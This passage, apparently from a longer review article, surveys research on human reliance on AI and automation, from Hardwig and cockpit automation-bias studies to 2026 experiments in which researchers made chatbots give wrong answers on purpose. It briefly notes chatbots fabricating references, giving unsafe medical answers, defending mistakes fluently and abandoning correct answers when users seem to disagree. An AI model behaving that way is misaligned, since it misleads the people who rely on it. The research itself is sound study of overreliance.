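# How reliance on AI affects what people believe and whom they trust

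## What do epistemic dependence and credulity mean, and when is trusting an AI a mistake?

Relying on an AI system means acting on its output or adopting it as one's own view, whether that output is an answer to a factual question, an explanation or advice. Many people now rely on chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that reply to questions in ordinary language. In a nine-country survey described by Felix Simon (2026) in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. In the United States, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and political science study how relying on AI affects people's beliefs and their trust in other sources. The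 worries range from a wrong date copied into an essay to damage to democracy.

Reliance is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and people can have one without much of the other. In the survey Simon describes, 75% of those who used AI for factual questions said they trusted the answers. But when the researchers asked why people use AI, 64% chose getting a faster and easier answer, and only 21% said the information was more reliable than what they got elsewhere. More use therefore does not by itself show more trust, and it is even weaker evidence of more credulity, which is a readiness to accept claims beyond what the evidence or the source's record warrants.

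### Why dependence is no fault in itself

Epistemic dependence is the philosophical term for believing something by relying on another's knowledge, without having the evidence oneself. Anyone who accepts a chatbot's answer without checking it is in this position, but educated adults normally depend on others in the same way. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) opened *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believed in this way, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

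Hardwig considers a person A, who has evidence for a claim, and a person B, who has none. He argues that B can rationally believe the claim too, provided B has good reasons for thinking that A's belief is well founded. B's reasons are odd because they do not bear on the claim itself. A smoker who learns that oncologists have studied whether smoking causes cancer gains evidence that the oncologists have done the inquiry needed to know, but this does not strengthen the case that smoking causes cancer. Someone in the chain must have evidence about smoking itself. But Hardwig thinks B's belief can be rational even if B could never carry out the inquiry, judge its quality or understand its results.

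Hardwig calls it a romantic ideal to think that a responsible person should learn enough to check what experts say. Someone who tried to do this on every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred, because a few evenings of reading do not match years of sustained inquiry. Asking other doctors about one's doctor is sensible, but it only adds another expert to depend on.

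Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper whose 99 authors measured the lifetimes of certain short-lived particles. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps 50 more, and then five groups in different places divided up the analysis. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. If beliefs that depend on other people's work could not count as knowledge, nobody would know most of modern physics.

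Hardwig thought a layman can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to a layman than to another expert, who can test the argument directly, whoever makes it. He also conceded that laymen catch only the more obvious quacks, and that a careful person can still be fooled by a false claim to expertise.

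That concession makes the scheme hard to apply to AI. B's good reason was that A had done the inquiry, but a chatbot that summarises medical research has not run the trials. The user needs other reasons to trust it, such as the system's record on similar questions or a look at the studies behind the answer. Some writers think such reasons are easy to find and that deferring to AI is usually rational. Either way, any fault lies in the user's reasons for trusting the source, not in the dependence itself.

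### Vigilance, and why trustful people need not be gullible

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) gave its name to the checks people run on a claim and its source before accepting it. Its argument begins with a conflict of interest between listeners, who want true and relevant information, and speakers, who want to produce some effect in the listener and can sometimes do that better with a falsehood. If listeners had no defences, listening would stop being worthwhile. People talk to each other constantly, so their defences presumably work well enough on average.

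Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had argued that people automatically accept what they hear and only afterwards, with effort, reject some of it. In one experiment, participants read statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. Other researchers ran similar experiments with statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", and no longer found automatic acceptance. This is a fair defence of human judgment, but vigilance takes effort, and people make little of that effort for things that don't matter to them, which include many of the questions they ask chatbots.

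On this account, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust but is compatible with ordinary trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust each other not to collide because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else, mostly without realizing it.

Listeners check whether a claim fits what they already know and whether its source is reliable. A reliable source must be competent on the topic and intend to share what it knows. Judging this anew for each topic and occasion is tiring, so people rely on general impressions, which they form quickly. In a study that Sperber and colleagues cite, participants who saw a face for a tenth of a second rated its trustworthiness, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit.

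General impressions serve people badly with AI if they rest on cues that do not vary with accuracy. Kubsch (2026) argues in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* that chatbots are distinctive because their prose is fluent and confident whether or not the answer is right. The communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested one such cue, conversational style, in an experiment described by McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant submitted one prompt and got back false information, such as the claim that ginger can beat chemotherapy as a treatment for cancer, in a more or a less conversational style. Participants who got the more conversational version found the information more credible,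 though both versions were false.

In experiments reported in *General trust and judgments of trustworthiness* (Kosugi and Yamagishi, 1998), trustful people were more sensitive than distrustful people to information suggesting that somebody was untrustworthy. This is a reason to doubt that the most distrustful users of AI are the safest. Many people nonetheless associate distrust with intelligence. For *Trust and Social Intelligence* (2011), the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi asked hundreds of Japanese students about two proverbs, one advising people to regard everyone as a thief and the other promising that they will meet no devils as they go through the world. By 66% to 34%, the students thought that believers in the thief proverb were smarter.

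Yamagishi explains this as a vicious circle. People who expect the worst avoid dealing with strangers, so they get little practice at telling honest strangers from dishonest ones. When they do take a risk, they choose badly, which confirms their distrust. People who are good at reading others can trust more people with less risk.

*The Association Between the Level of General Trust and the Judgment Accuracy* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2020) later tested how strong the link is. The researchers gave 107 first-year women students in Japan 500 yen each and let them put any part of it into a group pot, which was doubled and shared out equally. The students then sat round a table and guessed who had put in at least half. They were right 55% of the time, and those who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in people in general did slightly better (a correlation of 0.22). More trusting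 students were better at recognising the generous, but in the raw figures they were no better at recognising the stingy (a correlation of −0.04). A correlation of 0.22 appeared for the stingy only after the researchers adjusted for personality, the make-up of each group and each student's general tendency to guess "generous". These results cast doubt on the idea that trust and gullibility are the same thing. However, the overall correlation is small and does not show which way the influence runs, and judging people face to face is rather unlike judging a paragraph of text from a machine.

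### Two acceptance rates

Hashimoto and colleagues scored their students separately on generous and stingy people, and trust in AI needs the same separation. We need to know how often a user accepts the AI's answer when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. Either rate is nearly useless alone, because a person who accepts only 20% of wrong answers may be discerning or may reject nearly everything.

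Suppose an AI answers 95% of questions correctly, and two people use it. User A accepts 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. User B accepts 70% and 20%, respectively. User A therefore accepts a right answer on 85.5% of all questions (0.95 × 0.90) and a wrong answer on 4% (0.05 × 0.80).

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right answers | 90% | 70% |
| Accepts wrong answers | 80% | 20% |
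| Takes on a true answer | 85.5% of questions | 66.5% of questions |
| Takes on a false answer | 4% of questions | 1% of questions |

B is plainly the better judge. B's two rates are 50 points apart and A's only 10, so A hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Yet in every hundred questions, A accepts 19 more true answers than B and 3 more false ones. Someone who accepted every answer would end up with even more true ones, 95, along with 5 false ones.

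Whether A or B is better off depends on how much harm a false belief does. With this AI, B's caution is the better policy only if accepting a false answer does more than about six times as much harm as accepting a true one does good (19 divided by 3). That may well be the case for a drug dose, but it isn't for a pub quiz. The AI's accuracy matters just as much. If a false answer does as much harm as a true one does good, A is better off when the AI is right more than 75% of the time, and B is better off when it is right less often. The calculation also assumes that B gets nothing from a rejected answer. If B looks the matter up instead, B may lose only time.

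Trust calibration is psychologists' term for how closely a person's trust in a source follows its reliability. The example shows why it has to be measured both overall and case by case. A accepts 89.5% of answers from an AI that is right 95% of the time, which looks like a good match overall, but A is poor at judging individual answers. B accepts only 67.5%, too few for so accurate a system, but picks them well. Kubsch describes this with two terms from signal detection theory. *Sensitivity* is how well a person tells sound output from unsound, and the *criterion* is how readily they trust in general. A warning that AI makes mistakes could move a person's criterion, so that they accept fewer answers, sound and unsound alike, without improving their sensitivity. Similarly, the health chatbot experiment gave participants false information, so it cannot show whether a chatty style also makes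 people readier to accept true answers.

Researchers call it overreliance when a person adopts a system's output even though it is wrong, or adopts it more often than its accuracy warrants. Older research on cockpits and control rooms uses a related term, automation bias, for the tendency to follow an automated aid over other available information. Neither term quite settles when an individual act of trust is a mistake. Kubsch proposes judging it by the evidence the person had. By this standard, a reader who accepts a false claim has still trusted well if nothing they know gives them reason to doubt it. Accepting a claim because it sounded confident is a mistake, even if the claim turns out to be true. This seems right as a standard for blame, but experimenters can rarely see people's reasons, so they mostly count accepted errors.

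Accuracy also varies from task to task, which a single figure such as 95% doesn't show. Kubsch cites two checks of AI output. In research proposals that a leading model drafted without access to the literature, 44.5% of the references were fabricated. In an audit of public chatbots, physicians judged 5–13% of the answers to patients' questions unsafe. Someone who has learned from a hundred good answers about cooking or spreadsheets to accept nearly everything can be well calibrated on those topics but far too trusting when they ask for citations.

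### Four claims that need separate evidence

Public discussion of AI and judgment tends to run together four claims:

1. People accept wrong answers from AI.
2. Their unaided judgment weakens, meaning that they do worse once the AI is taken away.
3. They become more credulous towards every source, including colleagues, newspapers and strangers on the phone.
4. Crime or political harm follows, for instance more successful fraud, or democratic backsliding, which is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, media freedom or checks on power, usually by elected incumbents.

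The evidence is strong for the claim about wrong answers, mixed for unaided judgment, thin for general credulity, and mostly absent for crime and politics. Because each claim sounds like a natural consequence of the one before, readers may accept the later ones based on evidence that supports only the first.

Accepting a wrong answer from an AI does not necessarily mean that a person's judgment has weakened. They may have been saving effort, and might have worked out the right answer alone. To show that judgment has weakened, researchers have to take the AI away and compare people who had been using it with similar people who had not. A person whose AI never made a mistake could also lose a skill through disuse, without ever accepting a wrong answer.

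People can lose a skill through relying on AI without becoming more credulous. A radiologist who reads scans less well after a year with an AI aid may be as suspicious of a sales call as ever, and one who notices the decline may become more careful. To test whether AI use makes people more credulous in general, researchers would need to vary how much people use it and then present them with true and false claims from sources unrelated to AI. They would need to measure how often people accept each kind of claim, because people who come to believe more true claims and no more false ones have become better informed. A survey finding that heavy users of AI are trusting in general would not settle the question, because trusting people may have taken up AI more readily.

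Even if people did become more credulous, the effect on fraud and democratic backsliding would remain uncertain. Fraud also depends on how many people attempt it and whether banks and police stop them, and it can increase without victims becoming more credulous if AI makes convincing scams cheaper to produce. Democratic backsliding also depends on what those in power try to do and whether courts, parties and voters resist. If AI use and fraud both rose in a country over the same three years, the rise in fraud could have many other explanations, and a researcher would need to rule them out before blaming chatbots' effect on people's judgment.

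## What did research on automation find before chatbots?

Before chatbots, psychologists who studied reliance on machines mostly looked at ones that did one job, such as holding a plane on course or sounding an alarm when a gauge went out of range. Every event in their simulators had a correct response, so the psychologists could count errors exactly.

### The practice that automation takes away

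In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about control rooms in industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a process because they think operators are unreliable, but still expect them to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and automation removes that practice. Operators also tend to take over when the process is already behaving strangely, so they need more skill than usual. Many operators in 1983 had learned by running plants by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that the next generation would have the same skills.

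Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to judge those decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because operators rarely have to step in.

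Her paper was mainly an argument, and later evidence supports part of it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Most could still control the plane well by hand, although only two ever practised with all the automatic guidance off. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step, and recognising failed instruments after the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings.

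The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. How often a pilot's mind wandered during automated flight was related to how well that pilot did on the thinking tasks. Bainbridge therefore seems to have been too pessimistic about hand control but right about diagnosis. However, the study had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, so it cannot show how much skill these pilots had lost. The study is also relevant to the claim about unaided judgment, which researchers have since tested among doctors who use AI.

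### Omission and commission errors

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied what people do while an automated aid is still switched on. They published their best-known experiment in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, and Skitka described the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each made eight short flights in a simple simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when they passed marked points on a map or when gauges entered a red zone. Half also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right but the aid could be wrong.

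Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others, which let the researchers measure two kinds of error separately. An omission error is missing something because the aid did not flag it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of them. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

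But the aid still improved performance overall:

| Correct responses, on average | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events where the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(Skitka does not give the 6.0 directly. It is what remains when the other two figures are subtracted from the total.)

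The aid led to about 11 more correct responses when it was right and about 6 fewer when it was wrong. If the students had kept behaving the same way, an aid that was wrong on more than about one event in five would have been worse than no aid. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier studies in 2007 and estimated that such aids become worse than no aid when their reliability falls below about 70%.

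These students trusted the aid less than its record justified. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Yet they relied on it in the cases where they should not have. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but professionals have behaved similarly. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics: Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which airline pilots received a false message announcing an engine fire during simulated flights. The researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down an engine, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

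Skitka also tried several remedies with another 144 students. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did putting the word "Verify" next to each instruction or telling students that they must check every one. Explaining omission and commission errors beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no detectable effect on omissions. This may be because a wrong instruction gives people something to question, but nothing prompts them to start checking when the aid gives no instruction.

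Findings on automation bias have held up well. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that novices and experts show the bias. All this work supports the claim that people accept wrong output from a machine, but it did not test whether they became worse at the task without the machine or more willing to believe other sources.

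### Why people check a reliable aid less

Researchers use "complacency" to mean monitoring an automated system so little that one misses failures one would have caught when doing the task by hand. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley treated it as a form of "misuse", or relying too much on automation, which they contrasted with "disuse", or neglecting automation that would help. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency largely to attention rather than a character flaw. It appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

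People who check an aid that fails once in ten times will often find a mistake. If it fails once in a thousand times, nearly every check takes time from other tasks without finding a mistake, so people learn to check less. In experiments, people caught more failures when an aid's reliability varied than when it stayed constant, which suggests that a steady record encourages complacency.

Checking less can be a reasonable policy. Suppose one aid errs on 10% of cases and its user catches eight in ten of the errors, leaving uncaught errors in 2% of cases. A better aid errs on 1% of cases, and its complacent user catches only one error in ten, leaving uncaught errors in 0.9%. The second user is a much worse monitor but ends up with fewer than half as many errors. That is a better result if all errors are about equally serious, but not if the rare ones are crashes. A lecture hosted by NASA makes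 the similar point that automating more of a task brings greater benefits when the automation works and greater problems when it fails.

Attention to other tasks doesn't explain every error, though. Later experiments on commission errors found that some people checked too little of the available information, some saw the contradictory information but discounted it, and others looked at it without taking it in. Telling people to check more does little for this last group, though it may help those who never looked.

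### When people abandon an algorithm and when they prefer one

Psychologists who study forecasting worried instead that people rely on machines too little. In this research, an "algorithm" usually means a statistical formula that predicts an outcome from a few facts. A review published in 2000 covered 136 studies and found that such formulas were about 10% more accurate on average than human judges at predicting health and behaviour. People often still preferred the human judge.

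Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, proposed that people lose confidence in an algorithm when they see it make mistakes. In their example, drivers who choose a bad detour themselves dismiss the mistake, but many become reluctant to use a GPS again if it chose the detour.

In the first of the five studies, 361 participants predicted how well business students had done on their course, using facts such as test scores and work experience. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Others saw the results of 15 forecasts by a statistical model, a third group saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at a dollar for each close forecast. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen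 it do better than they had. The same pattern appeared across the studies, the largest of which had 1,036 participants.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found what looks like the reverse. In experiments of this kind, people make an estimate, receive advice and may then revise their estimate. Researchers measure how far they move towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

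Logg and colleagues asked people to make numerical estimates about an image and to forecast the popularity of songs and people's attraction to each other. People gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Someone who guesses 70, hears 80 and changes to 75 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

The two results are compatible, mainly because seeing an algorithm make errors affects how much people trust it. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledged that people may trust an algorithm until they have experience with it. Their participants saw the true answer after every practice forecast, so they could notice every mistake. People who are simply given a piece of advice haven't seen a record of mistakes that would make them reluctant to use it.

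Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another person's. This doesn't fully explain why people reject algorithms, because in one of the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people turned away from the model after seeing it perform even though the human forecaster was an anonymous stranger. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

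The form of the choice may also contribute. Participants in the business-student experiment had to use the model's forecasts for every round or for none, whereas people can move partway toward an adviser's estimate. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly.

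Much of this also explains why Skitka's students followed their aid so readily. They were busy, and following the aid saved them effort. In the business-student experiment, participants had to make their own ten forecasts whichever option they chose, so choosing the model saved them no work. Nobody pointed out most of the errors Skitka's students made during the flights, while every mistake by the statistical model appeared next to the true answer. People will probably overrely on an aid when they need its help and don't notice its errors, and they may drop it too soon when they see its errors clearly and have another option.

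### Search engines and memory

Search engines brought a different kind of reliance, because people used them to look up almost any kind of fact. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published *Google Effects on Memory*, which reported four experiments. In one, participants typed trivia into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would be erased. Those who expected it to be erased remembered more. In another experiment, participants saved statements to folders with names like FACTS and DATA. They later recalled about half of the folders but only about a quarter of the statements. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner concluded that people were treating the computer rather like a knowledgeable colleague, remembering where to find a fact instead of the fact itself.

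Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues published repeats of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, mostly with much larger samples, and 13 succeeded. The experiment they repeated from *Google Effects on Memory* failed. It had tested whether hard questions make people think of computers, by measuring how quickly they named the colour of words such as "Google". That failure does not directly count against the experiments on saved facts. Schooler and Storm repeated the comparison of saved and erased facts in 2021 and found that people remembered saved facts less well only if they had reason to think that the saving worked. The effect therefore looks more like a sensible choice to rely on the computer than a failing memory.

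People can also lose track of which knowledge is their own. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had some participants look up answers online to questions such as how a zip works, while others did not search. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, such as how tornadoes form, without outside help, and the searchers rated themselves higher. Reading the same material without searching for it did not have this effect, so the information alone does not explain the higher ratings.

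Eliseev and Marsh replicated this in 2023 and found a possible reason. People who merely saw a list of search results with short previews before reading the explanations became as confident as people who had searched. The previews seem to make the explanations feel familiar, and people mistake this familiarity for knowledge. Although these studies show people misjudging what they know, they do not show that people believe more falsehoods or become easier to fool.

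### What changes when the aid can converse

A chatbot answers questions about nearly anything, so its users cannot learn how reliable it is in the way a pilot might learn how reliable one warning light is. Skitka's students could also check the aid against accurate gauges on the same screen. To check a chatbot's answer, the user usually has to open another source and may have to judge whether that source is any good.

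Mistakes are also harder to see with a chatbot. A forecaster eventually learns how the business student did, but someone who asks a chatbot about medieval history may never find out that the answer was wrong. If people turn against algorithms mainly after seeing them err, this reaction will offer little protection where errors stay hidden. A list of search results names several sources, whereas a chatbot often combines them into one answer. Readers who remember where they found something may then remember only that they asked the chatbot.

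Conversation could reduce or increase the errors people make when they rely on a machine. Users can ask a chatbot for its evidence, point out a contradiction or request the best case against its answer, which they can't do with an alarm. But the chatbot can respond with a fluent defence of a mistake, or give up a correct answer because the user seems to disagree. Users are also reading an answer they asked for, rather than glancing at a gauge while steering with a joystick, so competing tasks may cause less complacency. The error rates from cockpit studies therefore cannot be assumed to apply to chatbots, and researchers have had to run new experiments in which a chatbot gives people wrong answers.

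## How often do people accept wrong answers from AI?

In experiments from 2026, people who asked a chatbot a question and got a wrong answer accepted it most of the time. Three teams tested this with reasoning puzzles, questions about news videos and questions about films. Each team planned the AI's wrong answers in advance, so it knew which answers people should reject. None tested whether people afterwards became worse at the task or more willing to believe other sources.

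### Following a wrong answer and being misled by one

In January 2026, Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School described what they call cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reports three studies with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. The studies used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the original test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

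In the first study, 121 people solved the puzzles alone. Another 238 had ChatGPT on the same screen and could use it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong.

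News reports usually quote a different figure. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, for example, reported that participants accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time. The exact rate was 79.8%, but it covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. They consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it would have given a wrong answer, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798).

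Even 42% overstates the harm, because many people would have made the same mistake alone. Someone who already thinks the ball costs 10 cents is no worse off when a chatbot gives the same wrong answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts people as overrelying only if they start with the right answer and then switch to the AI's wrong one. Shaw and Nave did not collect first answers, so they could not count switches, but the fall in accuracy allows a rough estimate. If the chatbot made no difference to people who left it unopened, the whole fall of 14.3 points came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which people consulted it, which means accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points. So out of every 100 wrong answers that people received, they followed about 80, and roughly 27 led them to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved.

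People who said they trusted AI more followed more of the wrong answers. People who did better on a two-minute intelligence test followed fewer.

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people in the United States and Britain three rounds of questions on subjects such as the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. Each round had three questions and three YouTube videos, and each video contained the answer to one question. A control group had only the videos. A second group also had an AI assistant that had processed the videos and was meant to be helpful in all three rounds. The third group's assistant was helpful for two rounds, then gave plausible false answers in the last without warning. It was right 90–97% of the time in the first two rounds and 8–10% in the third. People could check the assistant's answers by watching the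 videos.

In the deceptive round, people who had not watched the relevant part of the video got only about 20% of the questions right, 29–32 points below people in the control group who had also skipped it. Among people who had watched it, the deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by only 5–9 points. Watching probably protected them, but participants chose what to watch, so those who watched may also have been more careful in general.

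Some people became suspicious. With short videos, participants asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part on 15.7% of questions in the deceptive round, compared with 7.9% in the same round when the assistant was helpful. But most did not check, and they had been checking less as the experiment went on. Among people with long videos and a helpful assistant, the share of questions answered by asking the AI alone rose from 37% in the first round to 59% in the third. This is consistent with research on automation, which shows that people monitor a reliable aid less.

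### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second study, people under time pressure didn't rely on the chatbot more, although the researchers had expected them to. The study had 485 people do the puzzles, about half of them with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. People with the time limit opened the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for the others, and followed its wrong answers about as often. On one puzzle that everyone did without AI, 32.6% of the people with the time limit were right, compared with 46.9% of the others. But people with the time limit who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right when its answers were right, so accurate AI answers more than made up for the lack of time.

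Rewards and feedback had a larger effect. In the third study, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot when they had consulted it.

| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
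| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

With rewards and feedback, people rejected more than twice as many wrong answers and followed slightly more of the right ones. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong answers grew from about 8 percentage points to about 35, so they had become better at telling the two apart. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers. When the chatbot was wrong, they got 45.5% of the puzzles right, while people with the same rewards got 64.2% right without AI.

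Shaw and Nave introduced the rewards and the feedback together, so it is unclear which helped. Seven puzzles are also too few to show how people learn from an AI's mistakes over repeated use. Other studies have tested this, including *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026).

### Why fewer people say "I don't know"

People who are unsure can also decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Language models tend to make up such details because they learn largely from online text, which rarely describes them. The model used, Step 3.5 Flash,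 almost always got the questions wrong. Participants could write "I don't know" or leave any answer blank.

In Study 1a, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers in Study 1b. The share of "I don't know" responses was then 44% without AI and 3% with it.

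In the next three studies, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money when they declined to answer. The researchers explained the payments once in Study 2 and repeated the explanation with every question in Studies 3 and 4. Participants in Studies 2 and 3 chose whether to ask the AI. In Study 4 its answer appeared automatically, much as search engines now place AI summaries above their results.

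| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

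People relied on the AI a little less when money was at stake. In Study 3, for instance, participants with money at stake consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for the others, and they gave more correct answers. But even with money at stake, people declined to answer no more than 8% of the questions. It also made little difference whether people had asked for the AI's advice or were shown it without asking. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no such effect in any of the three studies.

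Under these payments, it makes sense to answer only if you think you are at least 50% likely to be right. In Study 4, participants with money at stake but no AI got 27% of the questions right and about 34% wrong, which works out to a loss of less than a cent per question. Participants who saw the AI's answers got 14% right and about 79% wrong, a loss of more than 6 cents per question.

Some people must have given up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, because they got far fewer questions right with the AI than without it. If they had used it only on questions they would otherwise have declined, they would have got just as many right. Many seem to have copied nearly all of the AI's answers. One of the 18 recorded answers, that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, counted as correct under the researchers' scoring, and another, which described white shirts with blue trim, may have too.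 Anyone who copied every answer would therefore have scored between 6% and 11% on average. Participants in Study 4 with no money at stake scored 7%, which is within that range.

Participants were also more confident with the AI. In Study 2, those with neither AI nor money at stake rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right, so on the whole they judged their own knowledge well. With the AI, participants' average confidence was 75.9, but they got 10% right.

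Shaw and Nave's first study also found higher confidence with AI, at 77.0% compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Better accuracy justified some of this difference, since people with the chatbot got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 45.8%, but the gap in confidence was about twice as large. When Shaw and Nave asked about confidence after each puzzle in their third study, people were no less confident when the chatbot had been wrong. Møller and colleagues found no rise in confidence, perhaps because it was already about 4.5 out of 5 without AI, but it did not fall when the assistant began to deceive people. The evidence that AI makes people more confident is a little mixed, but all three teams found that people felt at least as sure of themselves with a misleading AI as without AI.

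### Is it a mistake to defer to a source that is usually right?

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than most people's chatbots are on everyday questions. People who have found a chatbot usually right have good reason to accept its answers, just as Hardwig's layman has good reason to accept an expert's. If an experimenter then secretly makes the chatbot wrong, people will make many errors, but those errors may not show poor judgment.

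Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the AI is statistically better. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave says that AI is often right and that surrendering makes sense when it is.

Shaw and Nave's figures can also show how accurate an AI has to be before it helps. If the AI is right with probability *p*, having it available changes a person's accuracy on average by

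25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) percentage points.

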